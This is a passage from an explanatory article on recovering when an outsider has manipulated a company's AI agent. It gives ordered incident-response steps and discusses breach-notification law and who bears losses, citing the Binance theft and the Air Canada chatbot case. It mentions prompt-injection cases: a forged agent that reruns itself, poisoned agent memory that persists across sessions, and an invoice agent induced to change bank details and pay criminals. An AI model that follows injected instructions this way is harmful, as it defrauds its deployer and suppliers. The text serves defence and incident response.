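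Binance said that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, roughly 45 percent, had been frozen or intercepted by November 3. Makhana Mornings cautions that this money has not necessarily been returned, and that the figure depends on market prices and further checks. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group for the theft, which North Korea denies.

### Recovering, in order

A company that suspects someone has manipulated its agent should do the following. The first two steps should take minutes.

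1. **Stop the agent.** This includes its scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started, since the forged ChatGPT agent in Zenity's demonstration ran again every few minutes. The company should also hold payments that haven't left yet and call the bank about those that have. It should save a copy of the agent's machine and memory before deleting anything, because they may contain the only evidence of what happened.

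2. **Revoke its tokens.** A stolen credential can keep working after the agent has stopped. Somebody should cancel every credential the agent could read, not just the one it apparently misused, and then test that the old ones no longer work, which would have exposed Cline's mistake. After the theft, Binance retired the credentials and tokens of the affected engineers and rebuilt systems (Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

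3. **Check its memory and instruction files.** New tokens don't help if the agent still carries the attacker's instructions. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among four attacks that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026, and about half of the attacks in *The Promptware Kill Chain* could survive a session. It is safer to restore memory, instructions and settings from before the first suspicious content than to delete the sentences that look wrong. If nobody knows when that content arrived, the company should start again with an empty memory.

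4. **Trace what it touched.** Starting from the attacker's text, an investigator follows the log forward through every record changed, message sent, file opened and program installed. For the invoice agent, this means checking every bank account changed since the first suspicious email by phoning the suppliers. The investigator should also search other agents' logs for the same text, since an attacker may have sent it to several of them. Where the logs have gaps, the company has to assume that the agent used all the access it had.

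5. **Notify those affected.** Suppliers need to know if somebody has changed their account details, and colleagues need to know if the agent sent them a harmful link. The company may also have to inform customers, regulators, its insurer and the police. It shouldn't wait for a complete investigation if an early warning would let people protect themselves.

The company should put the agent back into service only after fixing the missing check and repeating the attack in a test environment. Ideally, the agent should restart with fewer permissions, and the company should restore the others one at a time.

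### Who must be told, and who pays

Breach notification laws generally depend on whose data an intruder reached, so a company is unlikely to be exempt because an AI agent was involved. Meta notified state authorities and users about the Instagram takeovers even though it blamed ordinary code. Deadlines can be short. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, requires companies to tell the regulator within 72 hours about breaches that may put people at risk. A company will struggle to meet such a deadline if it first has to work out what its agent could read.

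Much less is settled about who bears the loss when an outsider fools an agent. Binance has pledged to cover all of its customers' losses, so its customers won't bear them if it keeps the pledge. But the pledge is not a legal ruling, and a smaller company might not be able to afford the same promise.

Existing law suggests that the company that deployed the agent will often pay first. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot misinformed them about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the case was a small claim that involved no attacker, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

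Recovering a payment from the bank may also be difficult. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most bank transfers between businesses. It generally leaves the loss with the customer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure the customer had agreed to. An agent that uses the company's valid credentials to pay a criminal will usually have satisfied that procedure.

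The contract largely determines whether the company can then recover money from the agent's vendor. Before deployment, a buyer should ask who pays if the agent follows an outsider's instructions, whether the vendor caps its liability, and how quickly the vendor must report a flaw and hand over its logs. Without the logs, the company may be unable to show in a later dispute whether the vendor's product failed, an employee approved the payment, or an intruder used a stolen token.
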